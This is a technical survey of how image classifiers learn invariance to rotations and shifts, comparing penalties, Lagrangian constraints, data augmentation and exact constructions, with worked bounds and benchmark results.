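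Under this premise every picture in a set poses the same prediction problem, so one answer is best for all of them. Some minimiser $f^\ast$ of the natural loss is therefore invariant. If $f_{\text{rob}}$ minimises the robust loss, then

$$L_{\text{nat}}(f_{\text{rob}}) \le L_{\text{rob}}(f_{\text{rob}}) \le L_{\text{rob}}(f^\ast) = L_{\text{nat}}(f^\ast) = \min_f L_{\text{nat}}(f),$$

so $f_{\text{rob}}$ minimises the natural loss too. When the premise fails, the price under cross-entropy is exactly the information that a picture's position within its set carries about the label. If a set contains a 6 and its half-turn, a 9, equally often, an ordinary classifier can bring its loss close to zero, while the best robust one pays 0.69.

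Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If pictures occur throughout each set and the loss is injective, every minimiser of the natural loss must be invariant, so a learner with unlimited data would become robust without any penalty. The proof requires a unique best answer, which is not quite the same as injectivity. Cross-entropy has a unique best answer for probabilities but not for scores, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

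Earlier researchers constructed examples in which robustness to small pixel changes must raise the natural loss, even with infinite data. Yang and colleagues reply that in those examples a picture belongs to more than one perturbation set, so the conditional independence fails. Their result therefore depends on the sets being disjoint.

### What training meets and what it does not

The learner's class must contain every invariant function, which no network of fixed size does. In a small class, requiring invariance can raise the robust loss greatly. A linear classifier, for example, scores a picture by a weighted sum of its pixels. For that sum to stay the same under small rotations of every possible picture, pixels at equal distances from the centre need equal weights, apart from interpolation effects. The score then depends only on the total brightness of each ring. A linear classifier whose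 output varies a little under rotation may have a much lower robust loss. A ResNet-32 is far more flexible, but nobody has shown that the functions it can represent include the best invariant one.

The penalty must also be zero for every picture that can occur. With adversarial training and the KL penalty, the upright and grid accuracies from 2019 differed by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 points on SVHN. They would have been equal if the network's answers never changed over the test window, so the penalty was not zero for every picture. The theorem's constraint forbids variation, while a penalty with a fixed weight only discourages it. Both theorems also concern the population, while training uses a finite sample.

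The paper's SVHN results fit the theorem for constant labels. A house number keeps its value when tilted by up to 30 degrees, and the penalties did not lower accuracy on upright images. The CIFAR-10 results fit less well. Small rotations rarely change what a photograph shows, so the theorem predicts no loss of upright accuracy, but the penalties did lower it. This does not refute the theorem, which leaves out limits of data, architecture and optimisation, but it means that such limits were large enough to affect accuracy.

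### How overlapping windows turn a 6 into a 9

Nobody knows where in its set $U(x)$ a photograph lies, so training searches a window of fixed width around every picture. Yang and colleagues set the half-width to the largest rotation between any two members of one set. A window of 30 degrees either way covers sets that span 30 degrees in total, such as tilts from −15 to +15. For a number that leans by 15 degrees, the search runs from −15 to +45, past the set's edge at +15. Since the window contains the set, training minimises an upper bound on the theorem's robust loss. One line of the proof takes the maximum over this wider window and treats an invariant function as constant there, although invariance was defined only on the set.

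Suppose now that pictures occur at every angle and that the window penalty is exactly zero for all of them. Let $x_0$ be an upright 6, and $x_k$ the same picture turned by $30k$ degrees, ignoring interpolation. Each $x_{k+1}$ lies in the window around $x_k$, so

$$f(x_0) = f(x_1) = f(x_2) = f(x_3) = f(x_4) = f(x_5) = f(x_6).$$

The picture $x_6$ is the original 6 rotated by 180 degrees, which people read as a 9. The network must give $x_6$ the same answer as the original, even though each comparison spanned at most 30 degrees. A narrower window only lengthens the chain. If the window is 5 degrees either way, the chain takes 36 steps.

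Disjointness rules this out. If $x_0$ and $x_1$ share a set and $x_1$ and $x_2$ share a set, both sets contain $x_1$, so they must be the same set. The windows around a full circle of pictures therefore cannot be the theorem's sets. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues allow one closed set per orbit, consisting of the part of the orbit on which pictures occur. An orbit is everything that rotations and shifts of any size can make from a picture. If pictures occur all the way round, the set is the whole circle. The invariance theorem still applies, and the best robust function gives 6 and 9 a probability of one half each. The no-trade-off theorem does not apply, because the label varies within the set.

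The definition can still fail when the data have a gap. If the data contain an upright 6 and an upright 9 that is an exact half-turn of it, the two lie on one orbit, so the appendix puts them in the same set. The main text would separate them, because it groups only pictures that small rotations turn into one another.

The windows are harmless if they leave a gap between the 6s and the 9s. Suppose 6s and 9s lean by at most $t$ degrees and the window extends $w$ degrees either way. The windows around the 6s then reach $t+w$ degrees from the upright 6, and those around the 9s reach equally far from the upright 9, so they meet once $t + w \ge 90$. With $w = 30$, they meet only if some pictures lean by at least 60 degrees, which photographed house numbers seldom do. But a training program that rotates every picture at random before computing the penalty around the rotated picture adds the largest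 such rotation to $t$.

Once windows do connect, both parts of the invariance theorem can fail. Suppose that one character occurs at only four angles from the upright 6, that people call it a 6 below 90 degrees and a 9 above, and that $f$ switches from 0.9 to 0.1 for "6" at 90 degrees:

| Angle | Share of pictures | Label | Probability of "6" | Worst loss in the 30-degree window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
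| 45° | 45% | 6 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 75° | 5% | 6 | 0.9 | 2.303 |
| 105° | 5% | 9 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 135° | 45% | 9 | 0.1 | 0.105 |

The average worst loss is 0.325. A penalty of zero requires the same prediction at all four angles. The best such prediction gives each label probability one half, with a loss of 0.693. The minimiser of the robust loss is therefore not invariant in this example, and requiring invariance more than doubles the loss.

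A classifier can give the right answers with a small, nonzero invariance penalty. If the probability of "6" falls steadily from 0.95 for an upright 6 to 0.05 after a half-turn, it drops by 0.15 every 30 degrees. The KL penalty is then at most 0.14 at every angle, although the KL divergence between the outputs at the two ends is 2.65. On such data, a good classifier needs a penalty above zero.

### Too much invariance as an error of its own

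Merging 6 with 9 is one case of a broader failure. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that networks are too insensitive to relevant changes as well as too sensitive to irrelevant ones. On ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any picture without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, adds that training for robustness to small pixel changes makes the problem worse.

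*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance adversarial example as an altered picture that stays within the allowed distance of the original and gets the same answer from the model, but that people now label differently. Their program makes such pictures by taking an MNIST digit, finding the closest training picture of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moving the digit towards it within the limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand and asked 40 people to label the results.

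One tested model had a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. On 100 automatically altered digits within that limit, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and the labels that people gave to the altered pictures 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificates were valid, since the model's answer did stay the same, but the assumption that the correct answer also stayed the same was false.

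Tramèr and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between pixel distance and meaning. If some harmless change is larger than the smallest change that alters the label, no limit on distance is right, because a tight one leaves the model free to fail on the harmless change and a loose one forces it to ignore the meaningful change. They prove that constructing a distance without this mismatch is as hard as solving the classification task. A smaller limit only partly avoids the problem. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often on the altered digits, but even training against changes below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable than undefended ones.

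One objection is that Engstrom's group found an opposite effect in the scores of robust networks, where pictures of different classes rarely have nearly equal scores. Tramèr and colleagues answer that they study something different, the final classification under bounded changes. Another objection is that their experiments cover only MNIST, which they chose because no other vision task then had models robust to large pixel changes. For photographs they offer examples and an argument, so the size of the effect there is still unknown.

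Another reply concerns rotations. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against small rotations and shifts combined with pixel changes, and these networks agreed with people more often than those trained against pixel changes alone. They suggest this is because some features, such as the number of bright pixels, happen to predict a digit in MNIST without defining it, and invariance to truly irrelevant changes makes those features less useful. The improvement was partial, since networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one. The criticism still applies less to narrow ranges of geometric transformations than to limits on pixel changes, because a person can look at a digit rotated by 30 degrees and check that it has kept its label. Yang and colleagues suggest setting the range by measuring the angles over which people's reaction times stay roughly constant.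 They reject invariance over whole orbits because large transformations can mislead people too.

### Can data show that labels are constant?

The premise $Y \perp X \mid U(X)$ is a claim about data, so a developer might hope to test it before adding a penalty. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance*, present a test that bounds both the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real asymmetry at a given sample size. Its null hypothesis is that applying any one transformation from a group to every input leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The test measures the average similarity between pairs of inputs before and after transforming one input in each pair. It does this for a few transformations from which all the others in the group can be built, and rejects invariance if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. Otherwise,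 the result is only that there is not enough evidence to reject invariance.

Checking every transformation for the worst asymmetry can be computationally intractable, but Soleymani and colleagues prove that the worst is at most four times the average, which can be estimated by sampling transformations at random. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Testing of Invariance* extends the approach to other distances between distributions. The guarantees can require a lot of data. With a similarity score between 0 and 1, an error probability of 5%, and an asymmetry of 0.2 on a scale that runs to 2, the formula from Soleymani and colleagues shows that about 47,000 pictures are sufficient for the four quarter-turns and about 900,000 for the twelve rotations by multiples of 30 degrees, though fewer may be enough.

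But the test can detect only whether pictures occur equally often at every angle, not whether rotation preserves their labels. Photographs of number tiles scattered on a table satisfy the null hypothesis because every angle is equally common, although a rotated 6 is a 9. In this case, a zero window penalty merges the two digits. CIFAR-10's mostly upright photographs violate the null hypothesis, although a small rotation doesn't change their labels. Rotations of up to 30 degrees also do not form a group, because two of them can add up to 60.

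Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, come closer to the premise. They test whether the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ is the same along a whole orbit, which amounts to $Y$ being independent of $X$ once the orbit is known. One version of the test works as follows:

1. Choose one representative of each orbit, say the digit in a standard position.
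2. Keep each picture's label and representative, but draw a new angle from the angles that occur on that orbit.
3. Repeat this $B$ times, and calculate each time how far the new picture–label pairs differ from a further random draw.
4. Reject constancy if the real data differ more than nearly all of the randomised copies do.

With $B = 19$ and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test rejects only if its statistic is larger on the real data than on all 19 copies. If the distribution of the inputs is invariant under a compact group, such as all rotations, the task reduces to testing whether the joint distribution of inputs and labels is invariant.

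Chiu and colleagues use a result from Shah and Peters showing that a test that controls false alarms over every distribution with the required independence has no power against any alternative. They avoid this problem by conditioning on part of the data, but must then know the distribution of angles on each orbit. They usually have to estimate that distribution from pictures with similar orbits, and the false-alarm guarantee then holds only in the limit of large samples. The test is hard to apply to photographs because a dataset rarely contains the same scene at two angles, so evidence about a label change has to come from other scenes.

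Other tests examine the average label at each input, which determines the whole label distribution when there are two classes coded 0 and 1. The method in *Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance* (2022) needs a known limit on how fast that average can change between nearby inputs, which is hard to justify for pictures. *Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices* (Christie and Aston, 2023) estimates the largest group that leaves the average unchanged, with a guarantee that the estimate eventually stops being too large. All of these tests concern groups, and a 30-degree range of rotations is not a group. The tests should reject constancy over the full circle for 6s and 9s, but that is not evidence against constancy over a 30-degree range.

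Developers have a more direct option for rotations, because a program can rotate any picture by any angle. They can have people label a sample of pictures at several angles, as Tramèr's volunteers did for altered digits, and end the range of angles where the labels begin to change.

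## What a small penalty value implies, and what a constraint adds

The theorems of Yang and colleagues assume a penalty of exactly zero. Real training ends with a small positive average penalty, which is informative about individual training images only when combined with the network's confidence on each one.

### From a small average to single pictures

Let $q$ be the network's probabilities on an original training picture and $p$ its probabilities on a transformed version. Suppose that on the original, label $a$ leads every other label by at least $m$. If some other label $b$ overtakes it on the transformed version, then $q_a - q_b \ge m$ and $p_b \ge p_a$, and therefore

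$$(q_a - p_a) + (p_b - q_b) \ge m .$$

The sum of all absolute changes in probability, $\lVert p - q\rVert_1$, is then at least $m$ too. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, turns this into a statement about the KL penalty:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \lVert p-q\rVert_1^2 \;\ge\; \frac{m^2}{2}.$$

A label with a lead of 0.5 can flip only if the KL divergence reaches 0.125. In the earlier example with three classes, the label lost a lead of 0.5 at a divergence of 0.23. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the divergence leaves the bound unchanged. Similarly, a label that leads by $M$ in score can flip only if the squared distance reaches $M^2/2$.

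Markov's inequality leads from the average to a share of pictures. If a share $s$ of the pictures has a penalty of at least $t$, those pictures alone contribute $st$ to the average, so $s$ is at most the average divided by $t$. With an average penalty $A$ and $t = m^2/2$,

$$\text{share of pictures that have a lead of at least } m \text{ and flip} \;\le\; \frac{2A}{m^2}.$$

For $A = 0.01$ and $m = 0.5$, the limit is 8% of the training pictures.

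No network reaches 8%, because Pinsker's inequality is slightly loose here. The smallest divergence at which a lead of $m$ can vanish is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-m^2)$. For a lead of 0.5, this is 0.144, reached when the probabilities go from $(0.75, 0.25)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. If 69 of 1,000 training pictures go from $(0.75, 0.25)$ to just past $(0.5, 0.5)$ at some angle, and the output on the other 931 never changes, the average penalty is 0.0099, although the predicted label changes on almost 7% of the pictures. The table gives both limits for an average of 0.01.

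| Lead on the original | KL needed to flip, by Pinsker | Exact minimum | Largest share that can flip, by Pinsker | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 50% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.830 | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Ruling out every flip requires a far smaller average, because a single picture could account for the whole sum. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and a lead of 0.5, the average would have to stay below 0.0000025.

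These limits hold if $A$ averages the true maximum over each transformation set, but the inner search may not find that maximum. A penalty that averages over random transformations gives no comparable limit. For example, if the predicted label for a picture flips at one of 31 angles, with a divergence of 0.23, and the prediction does not change at the others, the average divergence over the angles is only 0.0074.

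### Why a penalty weight does not set a level

A developer who wants at most 1% of the training pictures to lose a lead of 0.5 could aim for an average KL penalty of 0.00125, but choosing a penalty weight does not directly set that value. With a fixed weight $\lambda$, a change to the network that raises the penalty by 0.01 still improves the training objective if it lowers the loss by more than $0.01\lambda$. The weight sets the trade-off between loss and penalty, and the penalty's final value also depends on the data, the architecture and the training procedure.

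Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show how laborious the search for a weight can be. They wanted a network that used at most half of its connections, so they added the fraction in use to the loss as a penalty. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections in use, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. After five more runs, each halving the remaining interval on a logarithmic scale, they reached a weight of 0.221, which left 50.5% in use, within their tolerance of one percentage point. They add that a network sparser than necessary loses performance, but the experiment doesn't show this, because training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

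*Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity for a network that both classifies and reconstructs handwritten digits, where changing the order of magnitude of $\lambda$ greatly altered the trained model. The paper instead gives each picture its own limit on the reconstruction error. Applying the same idea to invariance would remove the problem with averages, because if every training picture had a true worst-case KL penalty below 0.125, none of them could lose a lead of 0.5.

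### A problem that no weight solves

A long enough search need not succeed either. Ramirez and colleagues prove this with a problem in one variable, in which $\cos x$ plays the part of the loss and $\sin x$ the part of the penalty:

$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \varepsilon .$$

The constraint level $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, is the largest penalty the developer accepts. Raising $x$ lowers the loss and increases the penalty, so the solution is the largest $x$ that satisfies the constraint, $x^\ast = \arcsin \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $x^\ast$ is 0.524 and the loss is 0.866.

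With a fixed weight, the problem becomes

$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \; \cos x + \lambda \sin x .$$

The second derivative, $-\cos x - \lambda \sin x$, is negative inside the interval, so the curve bends downwards and its minimum lies at one end. The sum equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $\lambda$ at $x = \pi/2$. For any weight below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the penalty is 1, twice the limit. For any weight above 1, it is at 0, where the penalty is zero but the loss is at its highest. At a weight of exactly 1, both ends are minima. No weight puts the minimum at 0.524. Even the weight that constrained optimisation theory associates with this limit, $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2} \approx 0.577$, puts the sum's maximum there instead.

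If the loss and the penalty are convex, meaning that their curves never bend downwards, a suitable penalty weight exists under standard conditions, though the developer still has to find it. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. In general, minimising a weighted sum can reach only the trade-offs between loss and penalty that lie on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, and the developer has to solve the constrained problem first to find out whether the desired point lies there. The cosine example was built to fail, so it does not prove that rotation penalties behave this way. The networks of Yang and colleagues kept their advantage in grid accuracy over a wide range of penalty weights, which gives no sign of a jump from one extreme to the other.

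Many developers prefer invariance but have no threshold in mind. A penalty may then suit the problem better, because a hard limit would impose a cutoff that the problem doesn't have. Ramirez and colleagues accept this and criticise penalties only for non-negotiable requirements, where they argue that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting the requirement. By this test, the 2019 experiments were a fair use of penalties, since Yang and colleagues wanted high grid accuracy but had no set level to meet. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a weight makes a requirement easy to relax unnoticed. Lowering a weight from 1 to 0.5 looks like ordinary tuning, while raising a limit from 0.01 to 0.02 visibly changes what the model must do.

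### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the form of a penalised loss but lets the weight change during training. The changing weight is called a multiplier, here $\mu$. For a loss $L$, a penalty $R$ and a level $\varepsilon$, the method looks for

$$\min_{\text{network}} \; \max_{\mu \ge 0} \; L + \mu\,(R - \varepsilon).$$

If $R$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the maximum over $\mu$ is infinite, so the minimum must come from a network that meets the constraint. Training alternates between the two variables:

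1. Start with $\mu = 0$, so that training begins with the ordinary loss.
2. Compute the penalty $R$ on a batch of pictures.
3. Replace $\mu$ by $\max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(R - \varepsilon)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Change the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers $L + \mu R$, and return to step 2.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.5$. If the first batch has a penalty of 0.21, $\mu$ rises from 0 to 0.10, and a second batch with a penalty of 0.17 raises it to 0.18. Once the penalty has dropped to 0.006, each step at that value lowers $\mu$ by 0.002. A fixed penalty weight is the special case $\eta = 0$.

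Ramirez and colleagues compared a penalty with a Lagrangian method on 400 points in two classes, requiring the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as penalty weights and as step sizes for the Lagrangian method. A penalty weight of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next larger weight, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. The Lagrangian method reached 70% for 15 of the 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of 84%. Its multiplier settled at 1.83, between the two penalty weights, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a weight that works. The Lagrangian method's advantage here was therefore convenience, and it added about 5% to the computing time per run, compared with under 2% in the sparsity task.

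The plain method fails on the cosine problem. Depending on $\varepsilon$, $x$ either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at one end of the interval, because even with the correct multiplier the solution is a maximum of the Lagrangian in $x$. Adding a term proportional to the current violation to the multiplier fixes this. It adds $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(\sin x - \varepsilon)^2$ to the function that $x$ minimises, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the correction. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the solution becomes a local minimum of this function once $\kappa$ exceeds about 1.5. Ramirez and colleagues used $\kappa = 12$ and recovered the solution at all eight values of $\varepsilon$ they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. However, $\kappa$ also has to be chosen, and they give this kind of tuning as a reason constrained training is not yet routine.

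### Constraining the loss on transformed pictures

Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, apply the Lagrangian method to transformed pictures. They measure invariance by the largest change in the loss over the transformation set, averaged over inputs. Since losses are never negative, this quantity is at most the natural loss plus the robust loss. They therefore minimise the natural loss and put a limit on the robust loss:

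$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{rob}}(f) \le \varepsilon .$$

A limit on the robust loss depends on the labels, unlike a limit on the change in the output. A constant classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so any limit below that excludes it. A wrong answer means that the true label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. By Markov's inequality, if the average robust loss on the training pictures is at most 0.1, at most about 14% of them get a wrong answer anywhere in their transformation sets. A limit of 0.693 or more does not bound this share.

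The exact maximum is too hard to compute, so the program samples transformations in a way that favours high losses. It starts from a random transformation and draws another as a candidate. If the candidate has a higher loss, it replaces the current transformation. Otherwise, it does so with a probability equal to its loss divided by the current transformation's loss, so a candidate with a loss of 0.1 replaces a transformation with a loss of 0.4 one time in four. Hounie and colleagues used two of these steps per picture. The resulting average loss is usually below the robust loss, so a network can satisfy the sampled constraint and still exceed the limit on the robust loss.

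For any fixed $\mu$, the method amounts to ordinary data augmentation with a share $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the pictures transformed, or half of them at $\mu = 1$. The multiplier $\mu$ needed to reach a given constraint level depends on the sample size, the architecture and the training algorithm, so Hounie and colleagues prefer to fix the level and let the multiplier adapt.

Hounie and colleagues compared their method with TrivialAugment, an augmentation method that needs no tuning, on a wide residual network and a broad range of transformations. Their method reached 97.85% accuracy against TrivialAugment's 97.46% on CIFAR-10, 84.89% against 84.33% on CIFAR-100 and 98.01% against 98.11% on SVHN. These figures are for ordinary test pictures and do not show how accurate the networks are under the worst transformation of each picture. In these experiments, Hounie and colleagues tuned the constraint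 level by searching for the best cross-validation accuracy.

The final multiplier was close to zero for constraint levels above 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and above 2.1 on CIFAR-100, which means that the constraint no longer affected training at those levels. On CIFAR-10, loosening the constraint past 0.8 raised the training error, so invariance and accuracy did not conflict in this case.

### What the duality results bound

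The theory behind these methods compares $P^\ast$, the lowest natural loss that a model can have over the population while meeting the constraint, with $D^\ast$, which is computed on the training sample with the order of optimisation reversed, so that the minimum over networks is taken first and then the maximum over the multiplier. Hounie and colleagues rely on a theorem by Chamon and others that bounds the difference between the two, called the duality gap, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

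Neither number describes the network that training returns. Hounie and colleagues state this limit themselves: a bounded gap does not guarantee that the final network is close to optimal, or that it comes close to meeting the constraint. A small example shows why. Let the loss be $1 - x$ and the penalty $x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.5. The constrained solution is $x = 0.5$, so $P^\ast = 0.5$. At $\mu = 1$ the Lagrangian is

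$$(1 - x) + (x - 0.5) = 0.5$$

for every $x$, and no other multiplier gives a higher minimum, so $D^\ast = 0.5$ as well. The gap is zero. Yet $x = 1$ minimises the Lagrangian just as well as $x = 0.5$ does, and its penalty is twice the limit.

Stronger guarantees exist for a randomised version of the method, which stores the network from every training step and draws one at random. In the example, a fair draw between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ meets the limit on average, though half the draws break it. Hounie and colleagues cite several experiments in which the ordinary version gave good solutions without randomisation. A developer who needs the constraint to hold for one network still has to measure the penalty on that network after training.

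Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, asks how much the relaxation from strict invariance to a positive level matters. His transformations are changes of environment, such as the different stains and lighting with which hospitals photograph cells. Let $P(\varepsilon)$ be the lowest natural loss when, in every environment, the output may change by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. If $P$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the level changes, then

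$$|P(0) - P(\varepsilon)| \le L\varepsilon .$$

When the duality gap of the strict problem is zero, $L$ equals the total size of its optimal multipliers. With $L = 2$ and a level of 0.01, the relaxation changes the lowest attainable loss by at most 0.02. Robey's full theorem adds a term for how well the networks can approximate an arbitrary function, and another that shrinks as the sample grows. Like the duality gap, the bound concerns optimal values, not the trained network.

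The bound is useful only if $L$ is finite, which can fail for the KL divergence. For the set that contains a 6 and the 9 made by rotating it half a turn, equally often, the best invariant loss was 0.693. A network that assigns the true label a probability of 0.535 on both pictures has a KL penalty of just under 0.01 and lowers the loss by 0.068. If the penalty is limited to a level of 0.0001, the network can still lower the loss by about 0.007. Dividing the level by 100 divides this gain only by 10, so no single $L$ works for all levels. Robey excludes this case by assuming that the label does not depend on the environment.

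His constraint also averages separately over each environment, which is weaker than averaging each picture's worst case. If each of 31 angles counts as an environment and a different 1% of the pictures flips at each angle, all 31 averages can be small even though 31% of the pictures flip at some angle.

### Penalty, augmentation and hard-wiring in linear networks

In one simplified setting, mathematicians can say exactly how far a fixed weight falls short of strict invariance. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, study networks that multiply the input by several matrices in a row. The whole network amounts to a single matrix $W$, but a narrow layer in the middle limits its rank, which makes the problem non-convex. Let $g$ be the matrix that rotates a picture by 90 degrees, $I$ the matrix that leaves it unchanged, and $G = I - g$. The network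 is invariant to quarter-turns exactly when $WG = 0$. Duan and Montúfar compare three ways of training with squared error:

- hard-wiring, which allows only matrices with $WG = 0$;
- data augmentation, which trains on all four rotations of every picture;
- a penalty, which adds $\lambda \lVert WG\rVert^2$ to the loss.

Hard-wiring and augmentation have the same best solution. The penalty's best solution approaches it as $\lambda$ grows, but reaches it only in the limit. For example, if the non-invariant part of the network is a single weight $w$ whose best value without a penalty is $a$, then minimising $(w-a)^2 + \lambda w^2$ gives $w = a/(1+\lambda)$, so a tenth of the non-invariant part remains at $\lambda = 9$. The penalty can also add points where the gradient is zero, though none is a false minimum.

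Duan and Montúfar checked this on 1,000 handwritten digits, leaving out the 9s because rotation turns them into 6s. The non-invariant part of $W$ fell towards zero during training with augmentation, but settled above zero with penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. When the penalty weight suited the problem, training accuracy was very similar for augmentation, the penalty and the hard-wired network, so comparing accuracies would not have revealed the difference. Augmentation needed four times as many images, while the hard-wired network had 49 inputs instead of 196.

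The proofs cover linear maps and squared error. Duan and Montúfar say the three solutions generally differ for more complicated networks or other losses, and cite experiments in which small non-linear networks trained with cross-entropy did not learn genuine invariance from data.

### Invariance by construction

Averaging makes any network, linear or not, exactly invariant to a finite group of transformations. For quarter-turns, replace the network $f$ by

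$$\bar f(x) = \tfrac14\big[f(x) + f(gx) + f(g^2x) + f(g^3x)\big].$$

On the rotated picture $gx$, the four terms become $f(gx)$, $f(g^2x)$, $f(g^3x)$ and $f(g^4x)$. Four quarter-turns restore the picture, so $f(g^4x) = f(x)$ and the sum is the same. This holds for any network weights and any picture, including pictures outside the training set, but it does not guarantee that the output is correct.

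The argument requires the transformations to form a group, so it fails for rotations of up to 30 degrees. The average for an upright picture covers −30 to 30 degrees, but for the same picture already rotated by 20 degrees it covers −10 to 50, so the result can differ. The transformations must also compose exactly, as quarter-turns do. The twelve rotations by multiples of 30 degrees form a group mathematically, but after interpolation the terms of the average no longer match.

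Averaging over infinitely many angles is also impossible. In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues instead choose one representative of each orbit and pass only that to the network. Their program computes the average direction in which the picture gets brighter along two circles around its centre, then rotates the picture until this direction points upwards. If the picture turns, the direction turns with it, so every rotated version leads to the same representative. The proof assumes that the picture is a continuous function and that the average direction is not zero.

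Gandikota and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, rotating every test image through 360 degrees in one-degree steps. The figures below are means of five runs with bilinear interpolation.

| CIFAR-10 network | Upright | Average over angles | Correct at every angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.98% | 40.06% | 1.31% |
| Random rotations | 85.54% | 75.99% | 44.71% |
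| Adversarial training with KL penalty | 72.28% | 70.29% | 51.05% |
| Pooling over four quarter-turns | 93.56% | 66.46% | 20.22% |
| Pooling and random rotations | 91.40% | 84.65% | 67.28% |
| Representative | 87.99% | 84.12% | 68.60% |
| Representative, pooling and random rotations | 90.47% | 87.92% | 80.07% |

Pooling here combines the features of four rotated copies before the final classification, and the argument for the average also applies to it. Its guarantee holds at quarter-turns but not at the angles in between. The adversarially trained network, which was trained on the worst of ten random rotations, lost more than 20 points on upright pictures. In the 2019 experiments, the same kind of training led to a much smaller loss, but the rotations were limited to 30 degrees either way.

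If the representative were exactly the same for every version of a picture, the three figures in its row would be equal. They differ because of interpolation and cropping at the picture's edges. The test program interpolates when it rotates the picture, and the method interpolates again when it rotates the result back, so the network receives slightly different pixels at each angle. The results therefore depend heavily on the interpolation used in the test. The representative method was right at every angle on only 34.57% of the pictures with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel, and on 74.49% with bicubic interpolation, which draws on more pixels. Gandikota and colleagues point out that such artefacts are more common in artificial tests than in photographs of turned objects, which a camera converts to pixels only once.

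Three-dimensional point clouds, which record an object as a list of coordinates, have no pixel grid and need no interpolation. On a benchmark of 40 kinds of object, the network PointNet classified 86.15% of objects correctly at their normal size, but almost none correctly at every scale from a thousandth to a thousand times that size. Dividing each cloud by the average distance of its points from the origin before classification gave 86.15% accuracy at every scale. Aligning each cloud with its principal axes, the directions in which its points spread out most, gave the same accuracy in the original orientation and at every rotation tested, but that accuracy was 74.12%, compared with 86.15% in the original orientation without alignment.

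An exact construction covers the whole orbit, so with rotations it must give the same answer for a 6 and for a 6 turned by 180 degrees, which looks like a 9. It can't be limited to a 30-degree range, as the rotations used in training can. It suits pictures with no natural upright position. On photographs of skin lesions, the representative method raised accuracy from 82.52% to 87.96% when a picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every angle. Accuracy on the unrotated pictures fell from 93.82% to 93.31%.

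## Testing some transformations and covering all of them

Most of the penalties and constraints described so far call for a maximum over the whole transformation set, but the inner search tries only a few transformations. For tried parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ and any quantity $g$, such as the loss or the KL divergence from the original output,

$$\max_{i \le k}\, g(T(x,\theta_i)) \;\le\; \sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\, g(T(x,\theta)).$$

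Random draws, grids and gradient searches each return a value found at some point in the set of transformations, so that value is a lower bound on the worst case. A penalty computed from it can be exactly zero even if the model mislabels the picture under another transformation in the set.

### How often ten draws miss a failure

Suppose a network mislabels a picture only when it is rotated to an angle within a 1-degree stretch of the 60-degree range from −30 to 30. A random angle misses the stretch with probability 59/60, and ten independent draws all miss it with probability $(59/60)^{10} \approx 0.85$. It takes 179 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that even ten draws make training about six times slower.

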